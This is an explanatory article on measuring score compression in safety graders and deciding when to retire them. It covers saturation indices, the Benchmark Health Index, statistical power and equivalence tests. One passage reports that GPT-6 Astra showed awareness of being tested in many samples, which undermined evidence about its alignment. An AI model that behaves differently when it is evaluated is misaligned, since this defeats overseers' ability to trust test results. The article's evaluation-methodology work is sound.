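# When to retire automated safety graders that no longer tell frontier models apart

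## What an automated safety grader does and what retiring one means

An automated safety grader is a program that labels or scores another AI model's responses for safety. The grader is often itself a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use graders because people cannot read enough responses. For example, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 models using more than 7.1 million responses and about 14.3 million labels for them. Companies publish these kinds of scores in their safety reports for new models, and they consider test results when deciding whether and how to release a model.

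When the most capable current models, known as frontier models, all get nearly the same score, the test doesn't help in choosing between them. Someone then has to decide whether to replace it, repair it or leave it alone. The right choice depends on which part of the test, if any, has stopped working.

### From a prompt to a score

Suppose a test includes the prompt "How do I get into my neighbour's flat without anyone noticing?" A testing program sends the prompt to the model under test. It then gives the grader the prompt, the model's reply and a written policy on what counts as unsafe, and the grader returns a verdict.

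A grader's labels depend heavily on its policy. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a study of safety methods that work on a model's internals, labels a reply HARMFUL only if it contains usable information that materially helps with the harmful request. A refusal is SAFE, and so is a general discussion of burglary that nobody could act on. A reply that starts with a warning and then explains how to slip a latch is HARMFUL, because a disclaimer does not cancel what follows it. The grader must also ignore the bad intent in the request and judge only the information in the reply.

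The program then turns the verdicts into numbers and averages them. With yᵢ = 1 for a harmful reply to prompt i and yᵢ = 0 for a safe one, over n prompts:

attack success rate = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

If 12 replies out of 1,000 are harmful, the rate is 1.2%. Some developers instead report the share of replies that are not harmful. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for that model, gives the share that are "not_unsafe", so the same result would appear there as 0.988.

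*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model grader as a function, R = P_θ(X, C), where R is the verdict, θ is the model's internal parameters, X is the response (or responses, if the grader compares several), and C is the context, including the policy and any worked examples. A developer who rewrites the policy changes C and so has a different grader, even if the underlying model is the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should not generally compare its scores with those in earlier cards.

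### Kinds of grader

The simplest graders apply fixed rules. A program might count every reply containing "I cannot" as a refusal. This takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it misclassifies a reply like "I cannot recommend this, but the usual method is…". Al Hasan and Biswas decided against rules because rules handle soft refusals, partial help, and help with a safety preface badly. Fixed rules work much better when the answer has a checkable form. For example, OpenAI tests models on 322 virology questions, each with four to ten statements, and a response earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one.

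A trained classifier learns from examples how to assign labels. *RAS* (2026), a paper on measuring safety through refusals, uses a version of the small open model Mistral-7B as its grader. This version had extra training for SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. It outputs 1 if the reply directly helps with the harmful request and 0 if it doesn't.

The term "language-model judge" usually means a general-purpose model that follows written instructions. The judge in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) labels each reply as an answer or a refusal, then marks whether that was correct. Refusing a harmful prompt is correct, but refusing one of XSTest's harmless prompts, which only look dangerous, counts as a fault called over-refusal.

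The distinction between classifiers and judges is loose. Al Masoud and colleagues count specially trained models as judges too, and the Mistral grader also receives a written instruction with every reply. The distinction matters mainly for maintenance, because a new policy may require only a new prompt for a general-purpose judge but new labelled data and retraining for a classifier.

### When the top scores bunch together

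The scores below are invented. Each test has 1,000 prompts, and a higher score is safer.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 99.4% | 71.8% | 97.0% |
| Model 2 | 99.2% | 71.5% | 90.8% |
| Model 3 | 99.1% | 71.1% | 84.1% |
| Model 4 | 99.0% | 70.9% | 77.6% |
| Model 5 | 98.9% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Gap between Models 1 and 5 | 0.5 points | 1.2 points | 27.0 points |
| Gap between the top five a year earlier | 9 points | 8 points | 29 points |

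Score compression is the narrowing of the gap between the top models' scores. It is clear on Tests A and B and slight on Test C. The remaining gaps on A and B are too small to show a real difference in safety. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone can easily separate two equally safe models by up to about 0.8 points on Test A and about 4 points on Test B.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark (a standard test with a fixed set of questions) saturated when statistics cannot reliably separate the top models and their scores are close to the ceiling, as on Test A. If the top models are inseparable but their scores are still some way below the ceiling, as on Test B, the benchmark has stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may recover, because a new way of building or training models can spread the scores out again.

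The two are hard to tell apart in practice because nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in its place. Their saturation index, a number from 0 to 1 that rises as the top scores bunch together, can therefore be high for both Test A and Test B, so anyone using it also has to look at how high the scores are.

### What a developer can retire

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) defines deprecation as no longer using a benchmark to evaluate current and future models. It also allows for partial deprecation, which means repairing the faulty parts and keeping the rest. Saturation is one of the paper's seven grounds for deprecation, which also include test questions that have leaked into training data and a high rate of errors in the answer key.

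When a test uses an automated grader, a developer can retire the prompts, the grader, the use of the score to compare models, or the use of the score as a minimum standard, and can often retire one without the others.

Retiring the prompts is the familiar case. OpenAI planned to do this with an older refusal test on which its recent models were close to perfect. Retiring only the grader is less common but can be the better fix. SEC-bench Pro, for example, tests whether models can find security flaws in JavaScript engines, the part of a web browser that runs a page's code. OpenAI found that the public grader could not accurately trace a demonstrated flaw to its cause, and that these errors limited the scores models could reach. It kept the test's 183 known flaws, which were still useful, and added an AI agent that audits how the model got its result.

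A test that can no longer compare models can still serve as a minimum standard. Test A cannot rank the five models, so a company that advertised 99.4% against a rival's 98.9% as a safety lead would be advertising noise. But suppose a sixth model scores 93%. A drop of six points on 1,000 prompts is too large to be luck, and the developer has good reason to hold the release until somebody has read the failures. A test that a developer keeps only as a minimum standard is called a regression check.

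OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks, the successor to its older refusal test, around conversations that its existing models handled badly. That helps separate models, but OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so it is hard to set a sensible pass mark.

### Why the scores might be equal

The most favorable explanation is that the models are equally safe in the respect that the test measures. The developer can then stop ranking models by the score and keep the test as a regression check. But models that score alike on one measure can still differ on another. Al Hasan and Biswas tested models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts for measuring both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Three small models almost never gave harmful help, with rates of 0.00% for Falcon-3-7B, 0.16% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.30% for Llama-3-8B. A table of those figures alone would look like Test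 A. Yet Qwen refused 0.80% of harmless prompts, Falcon 9.47% and Llama 11.12%. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so one rate gave essentially no information about the other.

Or the prompts may be too easy. Models that behave differently under pressure will all refuse a blunt request for bomb-making instructions. In that case the developer needs harder prompts and can keep the grader, as long as it can accurately grade the subtler replies those prompts produce.

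A test can also be too small to detect the differences it is meant to measure. In 2025, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking scored slightly below its predecessor, o3, on requests for personal data, and OpenAI attributed the difference to natural noise in the test. A test that is too small needs more prompts, and replacing the grader would not help.

Sometimes the grader is at fault. If it misses the same subtle kind of harmful help in every model's replies, models that differ will get the same score. Al Hasan and Biswas ran two judges from different model families over the same responses. The judges gave very similar results for over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance, where accuracy matters most in a safety test. People then have to check a sample of the verdicts by hand, and the developer has to correct or replace the grader if it fails.

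The last possibility, and the hardest to deal with, is that the models may behave differently when they are under test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A grader that reads only the reply could judge every reply correctly and still produce a misleading score. To fix this, the developer needs more realistic tests or evidence from the model's actual use, rather than more prompts of the same kind.

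Several of these causes can operate at once, and the table of scores looks the same whichever of them is responsible.

### Refusal tests and dangerous-capability tests

Most of the examples so far are refusal tests. The prompts ask for something harmful, and a high score means the model declined or found a safe way to answer. If the prompts are demanding and the grader is accurate, a full score is what the developer wants. Akhtar and colleagues note that on any valid benchmark, scores near the ceiling may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

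A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help somebody do serious damage, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. For some years models scored low on such tests, and developers could cite that as a reason to think a release was safe. This argument, which Transformer's article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* calls "safety-through-incompetence", fails once models approach full marks.

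The same reply can even make a model look more dangerous in one kind of test and safer in the other. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge relevant to making biological threats. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. But Astra had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and OpenAI also reports a score that counts those replies as correct, to avoid underestimating what the model knows. By that measure Astra scored 90%, above the threshold. In a refusal test, such replies would have raised its safety score.

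Anthropic ran into the problem with its early 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved about 100% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, with 30 attempts at each, and 66% of the tasks in a second test, CyberGym, with one attempt at each. Anthropic described all its cyber tests as saturated and no longer able to track progress. It seems to use "saturated" more loosely than Akhtar and colleagues do, since a model could still score well above 66%. The company had similar trouble with its tests of whether a model could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic could straightforwardly rule that ability out only if a model scored below certain thresholds, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees.

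When a model gets a full score on a capability test, the developer can no longer use that test to rule out danger, but the score doesn't prove the model is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight companies' testing, found that models had rapidly saturated the publicly described biology benchmarks and that the implications for real-world risk were uncertain. Retiring a saturated test doesn't restore the ability to rule out danger, so the developer needs a harder test or another kind of evidence, or else it has to act as if the model had the capability. OpenAI took that precaution with Astra in biology and kept the stronger safeguards in place.

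The old test may still be useful for smaller models, since one that scores badly probably lacks the capability. However, OpenAI treats such scores as lower bounds, because better prompting, further training or more time might draw out abilities that the test did not.

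## Measuring how closely the top scores are bunched

Before asking why the top scores are nearly equal, a developer needs to compare the gap between them with the chance error in the scores. A one-point gap could easily be due to chance on a test with 50 prompts, but much less easily on one with 50,000. Akhtar and colleagues designed their saturation index to account for both the gap and the error. They built it for ordinary benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and coding, but the arithmetic works for any score that is a share of items passed, including the share of replies a grader labels safe.

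### How the index works

The first step is to rank the models and keep the top five scores, s₁ to s₅, written as fractions (99.2% becomes 0.992). Akhtar and colleagues chose five because most of their benchmarks had scores for about five to seven recent, highly capable models. Using only three models makes the index less stable, while using many more than five would bring in older, weaker models and widen the gap between the top and bottom scores.

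The second step is to estimate the standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance error. For a score s on a test with n items:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α )

The textbook formula divides by n, the number of items, which is the case α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 by default, so they divide by the square root of n. A test with 500 items then counts as if it had about 22, and one with 100,000 items as if it had about 316. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they worried that dividing by n would give the largest ones tiny standard errors and artificially low saturation.

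That reason is debatable, because a test with 100,000 items can detect smaller differences than a test with 500. A better defence of the discount is that scores also shift with prompt wording and model settings, and adding items doesn't remove that error. But there is no particular reason to think the square root of n is the right allowance for it.

The third step is to combine the errors of the best and fifth-best scores into a standard error for the gap between them, and to divide the gap by it:

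SE(gap) = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

The last step turns R into a number between 0 and 1:

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 when the gap between them is one standard error, and to 0.02 when it is two. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins. The right-hand column, calculated from the formula, gives the size of the gap in each bin.

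| Bin | Saturation index | Gap, in standard errors of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

Akhtar and colleagues also give a significance test, which treats the top models as statistically alike if the gap between their scores is no more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual cutoff for 95% confidence. A gap of exactly that size has an index of about 0.02. Nearly everything in the "low" bin, from 0.02 up to 0.3, therefore has a gap too small to be significant, and a developer who takes "low saturation" to mean that an evaluation can tell the top models apart will often be wrong.

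The formula gives 0.95 for Test A from the previous section's three invented tests, where the top models score around 99%, and 0.99 for Test B, where they score around 71%. Test C has a gap of 27 points and gets less than 0.001. Test B rates as more saturated than Test A, even though its gap is more than twice as wide, because chance errors are much larger in the middle of the scale than near the top.

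### A worked example: MATH-500

MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. On the leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues used, the top five scores were 99.2% for OpenAI's o3, 99.0% for Grok-4, 98.3% for DeepSeek R1, and 98.2% for both GLM-4.5 and Claude Opus 4. The gap between first and fifth is one percentage point, or five problems.

With α = 0.5, the 500 problems count as 22.4, and the calculation is:

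SE(gap) = √( (0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4 ) = 0.0338

R = 0.010 / 0.0338 = 0.30

saturation index = exp(−0.30²) ≈ 0.92

This puts MATH-500 in the "very high" bin, which seems right for a test on which five companies' models get at least 98%.

With α = 1, all 500 problems count. The standard error of the gap falls to 0.0072, R rises to 1.40, and the index drops to about 0.14, so the same five scores on the same test now count as "low" saturation. But the gap still fails the significance test, which would require a difference of 1.4 points, so the textbook standard error supports the conclusion that these models are inseparable.

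### How much depends on α

MATH-500 is not unusual. Akhtar and colleagues recomputed the index for all 60 of their benchmarks with other settings and checked whether the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order and whether each one stayed in its bin.

| Change of setting | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that kept their bin |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
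| α = 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, so the order hardly changes when α goes from 0.5 to 1, but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep their bin. The change multiplies R by the fourth root of n, which is 4.7 for a test with 500 items and 7.1 for one with 2,500. If every benchmark had the same number of items, the order would stay the same. But the bin edges are fixed, so a benchmark whose R has grown that much usually crosses at least one of them.

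Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the underlying signal is stable and that most changes are between neighbouring bins, but their five case studies are less reassuring. The α = 1 column in the table below is calculated from their published figures.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
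| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 points | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 points | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 points | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

All five benchmarks change bins, three of them by more than one. The gaps on the last three benchmarks easily pass the significance test with α = 1, but none of the five passes with α = 0.5. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of 2,500 questions, the gap would have to be about 18 points to pass.

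Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless say that Humanity's Last Exam separates models well. They also say that the 6.7-point spread on TruthfulQA exceeds the evaluation uncertainty, although their table gives a standard error of 8.6 points for that benchmark. Both statements are more consistent with the textbook standard error than with the one they used.

A developer with many tests can reasonably use the index to decide which to look at first, since changing the settings doesn't change their order. But the index is a poor trigger for retirement, because a rule such as "retire any test above 0.9" would retire MATH-500 under one setting and keep it under the other, and the evidence doesn't favor either setting. Anyone who publishes the index should also give the value of α, the number of items and the raw scores.

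### What five identical models would score

One way to check a saturation index is to test it on a case where the right answer is known. If five models are equally good, every difference between their scores is luck, and an ideal index would be close to 1.

Even identical models will get different scores by chance, and the constant d2 can be used to estimate the gap between the highest and lowest. *On using the range to estimate the variability of small samples* (2024), an article from the statistics software company SAS, defines d2 as the expected range of a sample from a normal distribution. SAS's documentation page *D2 Function* gives its value for a sample of five as 2.3259. So with independent errors, the highest-scoring of five identical models will typically beat the lowest by about 2.33 standard errors of a single score.

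That typical gap can go directly into the saturation index. The results below are calculated on the assumption that the errors are independent and roughly normal.

| Items in the test | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.65 (moderate) | 0.07 (low) |
| 500 | 0.89 (high) | 0.07 (low) |
| 10,000 | 0.97 (very high) | 0.07 (low) |

The models are identical in every row, but with the default setting the label depends on the length of the test. The typical result reaches "high" at about 58 items and "very high" at about 660. With α = 1, the length no longer matters, but the typical label for five identical models is "low". The bins only make sense with the default α, and even then only for fairly long tests.

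This is awkward for safety work, where some tests have only a few dozen prompts. A developer with a 40-prompt test and five equally safe models would typically see an index of 0.65 and might conclude that the test still separates them somewhat. Chance also moves the index a lot on a test that short. The gap between the best and worst of five models varies by about 0.86 standard errors from one run to the next, and a shift of that size in either direction gives an index from 0.45 to 0.84. On a 500-prompt test, the same shift gives 0.80 to 0.95.

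Real tests depart from these assumptions in two ways. First, models usually answer the same questions, so a badly worded one may cause all five to fail, and their scores then rise and fall together. This makes the gaps between identical models narrower than calculated. Second, the normal distribution is a bad approximation when a 40-prompt test produces one failure or none.

The significance test has a related problem. Its cutoff of 1.96 standard errors of the gap, or 2.77 standard errors of a single score, is correct for two models chosen in advance. But the saturation index compares the best and worst of five models, which are identified only after scoring, and picking the extremes makes a large gap more likely. A University of Washington table of critical values gives 2.77 for two groups and 3.86 for five. By calculation, a developer who uses 2.77 to compare the best and worst of five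 identical models will find a "significant" difference about 29% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

On MATH-500, one score has a standard error of about 0.51 points when all 500 items count. The scores of five equally good models would typically span 1.2 points, and the correct cutoff is just under 2 points. The top five actually span 1.0 points, slightly less than luck alone would typically produce. On the invented Test A, the cutoff rises from 0.8 points for two models to 1.1 for five, and on Test B from 4.0 to 5.5.

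Showing that any difference between the models is small enough to ignore requires an equivalence test, because a gap below the cutoff does not prove that they are equal.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues used the index to study 60 text-based benchmarks. They chose benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, then added others to cover missing types, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, its size and who wrote the questions. Very few of the 60 are safety tests. One is AIR-Bench, which covers risks named in regulations and company policies.

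Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above. Akhtar and colleagues call all 29 saturated, although they describe one of them, LiveBench, as a case of stagnation. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 and top scores of about 79%. The 29 are best understood as benchmarks whose top scores are tightly bunched, whether or not those scores are high.

Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often. The share rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues fitted a regression with all the properties together. They suggest that developers keep optimising their models against the same fixed target until the differences between them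 disappear, but acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause.

The other consistent predictor was size, with larger benchmarks having lower indices. Part of this correlation comes from the formula itself, because the standard error depends on the number of items, n. If the best model scores 80% and the fifth scores 77%, the default index works out to 0.97 for a test with 100 items and 0.43 for one with 100,000. The practical advice still holds because a longer test can detect smaller differences, but the correlation is weak evidence that longer tests keep the top models' scores further apart.

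Many developers keep test questions secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and rejected their hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a substantial benefit from secrecy could easily go unnoticed. Their slides from June 2026 listed the protective effect of private test sets among the myths they had busted, which is more than four benchmarks can support. The result is a reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but it doesn't justify publishing a private safety test, since secrecy also keeps developers from training on the prompts.

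Several other design choices made no clear difference either:

- Open-ended tests, in which the model writes its own answer, were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. This comparison had reasonable numbers, with 31 benchmarks against 28 and similar ages in both groups.
- Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
- Widely cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after an adjustment for age.

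Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. Age and authorship are correlated in this sample, so even this finding is tentative. But it suggests that a developer replacing prompts that no longer separate models would do better to pay experts for difficult new ones than to change the answer format.

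In the same slides, Akhtar and colleagues warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in AI governance may be especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update them as fast as the benchmarks go stale. They consider a saturated benchmark with known flaws the worst case, since it creates false confidence that the question is settled.

### When the scores come from a grader

Akhtar and colleagues designed their error estimates for scores, such as accuracy, that are averaged over a fixed set of items. They caution that scores from a language-model judge and ratings from head-to-head comparisons need their own variance estimates. Their caution applies to most of the safety scores in the previous section.

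The effect of grader error on the standard error depends on the kind of error. If a grader labels each reply safe or unsafe and sometimes makes random mistakes, independently from one reply to the next, the formula s(1 − s)/n already accounts for them, because it depends only on the share of replies given each label. The mistakes may bias the score, but the standard error is still correct.

Other errors affect many replies together. If the grader mislabels every reply of one sort, such as fiction that contains real instructions, the developer learns little more from 200 such replies than from one. A change in the judge's instructions can also shift hundreds of verdicts at once. Akhtar and colleagues encountered this problem with public leaderboards, where different sites scored the same benchmark with different judge prompts. In these cases the textbook standard error is too small. With α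 = 1, this makes R too large and the index too low, so the test seems to separate models better than it does.

When a judge gives marks out of ten instead of a yes or no, s(1 − s) is the wrong formula. Akhtar and colleagues suggest two general substitutes. In a bootstrap, the developer draws items at random from the test, with repeats allowed, recomputes each model's score on the new set, and repeats the process thousands of times to see how much the gap varies. The developer can also run the whole evaluation several times and measure the variation directly. For a graded safety test, those runs should include fresh replies and fresh verdicts, and ideally more than one reasonable wording of the judge's instructions. The measured standard error can then replace the one in the formula for R, and α is no longer needed.

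Neither method reveals an error that the grader makes in every run.

### The Benchmark Health Index

In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They rated 158 benchmarks from 0 (least healthy) to 1 (healthiest), using a weighted average of three components.

The first measure, discrimination, shows how well a benchmark separates models. It combines the gap between the 10th and 90th percentile scores with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the full range.

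The second component, called anti-saturation, measures how much room for improvement is left. Most of it is one minus the average score, weighted toward stronger models. Zhu and colleagues judge a model's strength by how often it beats other models on all the other benchmarks, so that a benchmark does not influence its own rating. A fifth of the component comes from projecting the recent trend in scores 30 days ahead.

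The third component, impact, measures adoption. It is higher when more models, and stronger ones, have reported a score on the benchmark.

The weights come from a statistical procedure that favours components that vary widely across benchmarks and overlap little with the others. They turn out nearly equal:

health index = 0.326 × discrimination + 0.357 × anti-saturation + 0.316 × impact

MATH-500 scores 0.328 for discrimination, 0.072 for anti-saturation and 0.282 for impact. These give it a health index of 0.22, which ranks it 137th of 158, and the two methods agree on this benchmark.

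To check the index, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks that researchers widely regard as worn out, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, with five that developers still use to test frontier models, including Humanity's Last Exam. The worn-out group averaged 0.225 on the index and the active group 0.605. Some of that difference is expected, because they chose the active group for its presence in recent reports, and the impact component counts reports. But the groups also don't overlap on either of the other two components. On anti-saturation, the highest score among the worn-out benchmarks is 0.17 and the lowest among the active ones is 0.28. Zhu and colleagues claim only "face validity" for this check, meaning that the results look sensible. No independent measure of benchmark health exists to compare them with.

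The index is fairly stable. When Zhu and colleagues updated it in June 2026 with 16 more models, the benchmarks in both versions kept almost the same order (rank correlation 0.98), though three of the top ten changed.

The two methods can disagree sharply. Akhtar and colleagues rate the saturation of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, as "high", while Zhu and colleagues rank version 6 sixth of 158. The two groups may have used different versions, but the main reason is probably their choice of models. Zhu and colleagues include all 56 models with a reported score, weak and strong, and the middle 80% of those scores cover 47 points. Akhtar and colleagues look only at the top five, which score within four points of each other. Zhu and colleagues' ranking may be more useful to a company choosing between a small, cheap model and a large one, but the top five scores are the relevant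 ones for telling frontier models apart.

The health index also doesn't account for the number of items in a test. Its 2% threshold depends only on the range of the scores, so if every model scored between 98% and 99%, a difference of 0.03 points would count as real. For example, only four models reported a score on HumanEval, and the difference between every pair passed the threshold, even though HumanEval is in the worn-out group.

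A developer would need to change the health index before it made sense for a refusal test. An internal safety test appears in few or no public reports, so its impact score would be close to zero whatever its quality. If five models correctly refused every harmful request, the test would also score zero for room to improve and almost zero for discrimination. Zhu and colleagues propose demoting saturated benchmarks to basic sanity checks, so a developer following their proposal would keep the refusal test as a regression check.

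## What a small test set can and cannot show

Suppose a developer retires any test on which the two best models are "not significantly different". The models may be about equally safe, or the test may have too few prompts to reveal a real difference. The rule doesn't separate these two cases, so it is most likely to retire small tests, including some on which the models differ a lot.

### How many prompts it takes to see a difference

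Take two models that respond safely 95% and 85% of the time. The second fails three times as often as the first. The developer gives each model its own 40 prompts, so the standard error of the gap between their scores is:

SE(gap) = √( (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 40 ) = 0.066

The true gap of 10 points is only 1.5 standard errors, but the usual two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. With a true gap of this size, the test would detect a difference only about 33% of the time. This probability is called the test's statistical power.

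Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave a general formula for the number of questions an evaluation needs. With pass/fail scores p₁ and p₂, separate prompts for each model and 80% power, it reduces to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a model that scores 95% from one that scores 85% requires about 140 prompts per model. Distinguishing 99% from 98% requires about 2,300. A gap one-tenth as wide would normally require 100 times as many prompts, but scores near 100% vary less, so the increase is only about 17-fold.

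The table shows how often the developer's rule would retire a test in each case, calculated with the same approximation.

| Prompts per model | True rates 95% and 85% | True rates 99% and 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 93% |
| 140 | 19% | 89% |
| 300 | 1% | 83% |
| 1,000 | below 0.1% | 55% |
| 2,300 | below 0.1% | 20% |

Two equally safe models would trigger the retirement rule about 95% of the time. With 40 prompts, two models 10 points apart would still trigger it 67% of the time, so a retirement is weak evidence that the models are alike. If one model's true rate is 95%, the other's would have to be about 73% for a test this small to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

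Miller recommends doing this calculation before running an evaluation, and suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions. That figure comes from an example with invented but plausible inputs, in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. A thousand questions is too few for a refusal test on which the best models fail on one or two prompts in a hundred.

### What a perfect score leaves open

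Many safety tests end with no failures. If a model's true failure rate is f, its chance of passing all 40 prompts in a test is (1 − f)⁴⁰, assuming the prompts are independent. That chance is still 5% when f is 7.2%, so a perfect score on 40 prompts rules out only failure rates above 7.2%, at 95% confidence. With 300 prompts, the limit falls to 1%. For n prompts the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

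The usual error bar, the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a very different answer. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. After a perfect score, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports both this problem and intervals that extend past 100% on a real 20-question test of tool use. On a 40-prompt test, the interval passes 100% whenever a model has one, two or three failures.

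Errors near the ceiling are lopsided. A model with a true safe rate of 98% can by chance score much lower, but at most two points higher. If the developer runs 40 prompts, the normal "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 55% of the time, mainly because the model has a 45% chance of a perfect score.

Bowyer and colleagues compared methods for calculating confidence intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the normal approximation contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did badly, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend using either of two other methods instead.

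The first is the Wilson interval. Instead of using the standard error at the observed score, it collects every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, and uses each rate's own standard error to decide. For an observed rate p, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

In the 98% example, this interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time. The second replacement is a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior (here, that every true rate is equally likely) and updates it with the results. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval guarantees at least 95% coverage. Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary, though a developer who wants a cautious limit on the failure rate may not mind the extra width.

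| 95% interval for the failure rate | No failures in 40 | Two failures in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −1.8% to 11.8% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| Exact | 0% to 8.8% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 8.6% | 1.5% to 16.5% |

The upper limits in the first column exceed 7.2% because these intervals are two-sided and allow a 2.5% risk of error at each end, while the 7.2% limit puts the whole 5% at one end.

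The two results in the table also show that a difference can be far from significant even when one model is probably safer. If one model has no failures in 40 and another has two, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.49. Yet with uniform priors, the probability that the first model is safer is 88%. That is far from proof, but it gives no reason to think the models are equally safe.

Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands, but deliberately set no minimum size. When scores are near 100%, the number of failures is a better guide than the number of prompts, since two failures in 1,000 prompts still provide very little information about the failure rate.

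### Testing for equivalence

To show that two models are nearly equal, the developer needs an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the models differ by at least some margin and looks for evidence against that assumption. The developer fixes the margin beforehand. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the first model is better by the margin or more and the other to rule out that it is worse by that much. In practice, the developer computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies inside the margin.

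A small sample gives an interval too wide to meet the criterion for retirement, so a grader with too little data stays in service. Under the "not significantly different" rule, the same lack of data gets the grader retired.

The price is a larger sample. For two models that are both truly at 98%, with a margin of two points and 80% power:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.02² ≈ 840 prompts per model

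The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test. The 1.282 is larger than the 0.84 in the earlier formula because both one-sided tests have to succeed, so the 20% risk of missing a true equivalence is split evenly between them. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.84 here too. That would give 606 prompts, but the power would be about 60%, not 80%. Singh's published sample sizes need to be nearly 40% larger to reach the stated power.

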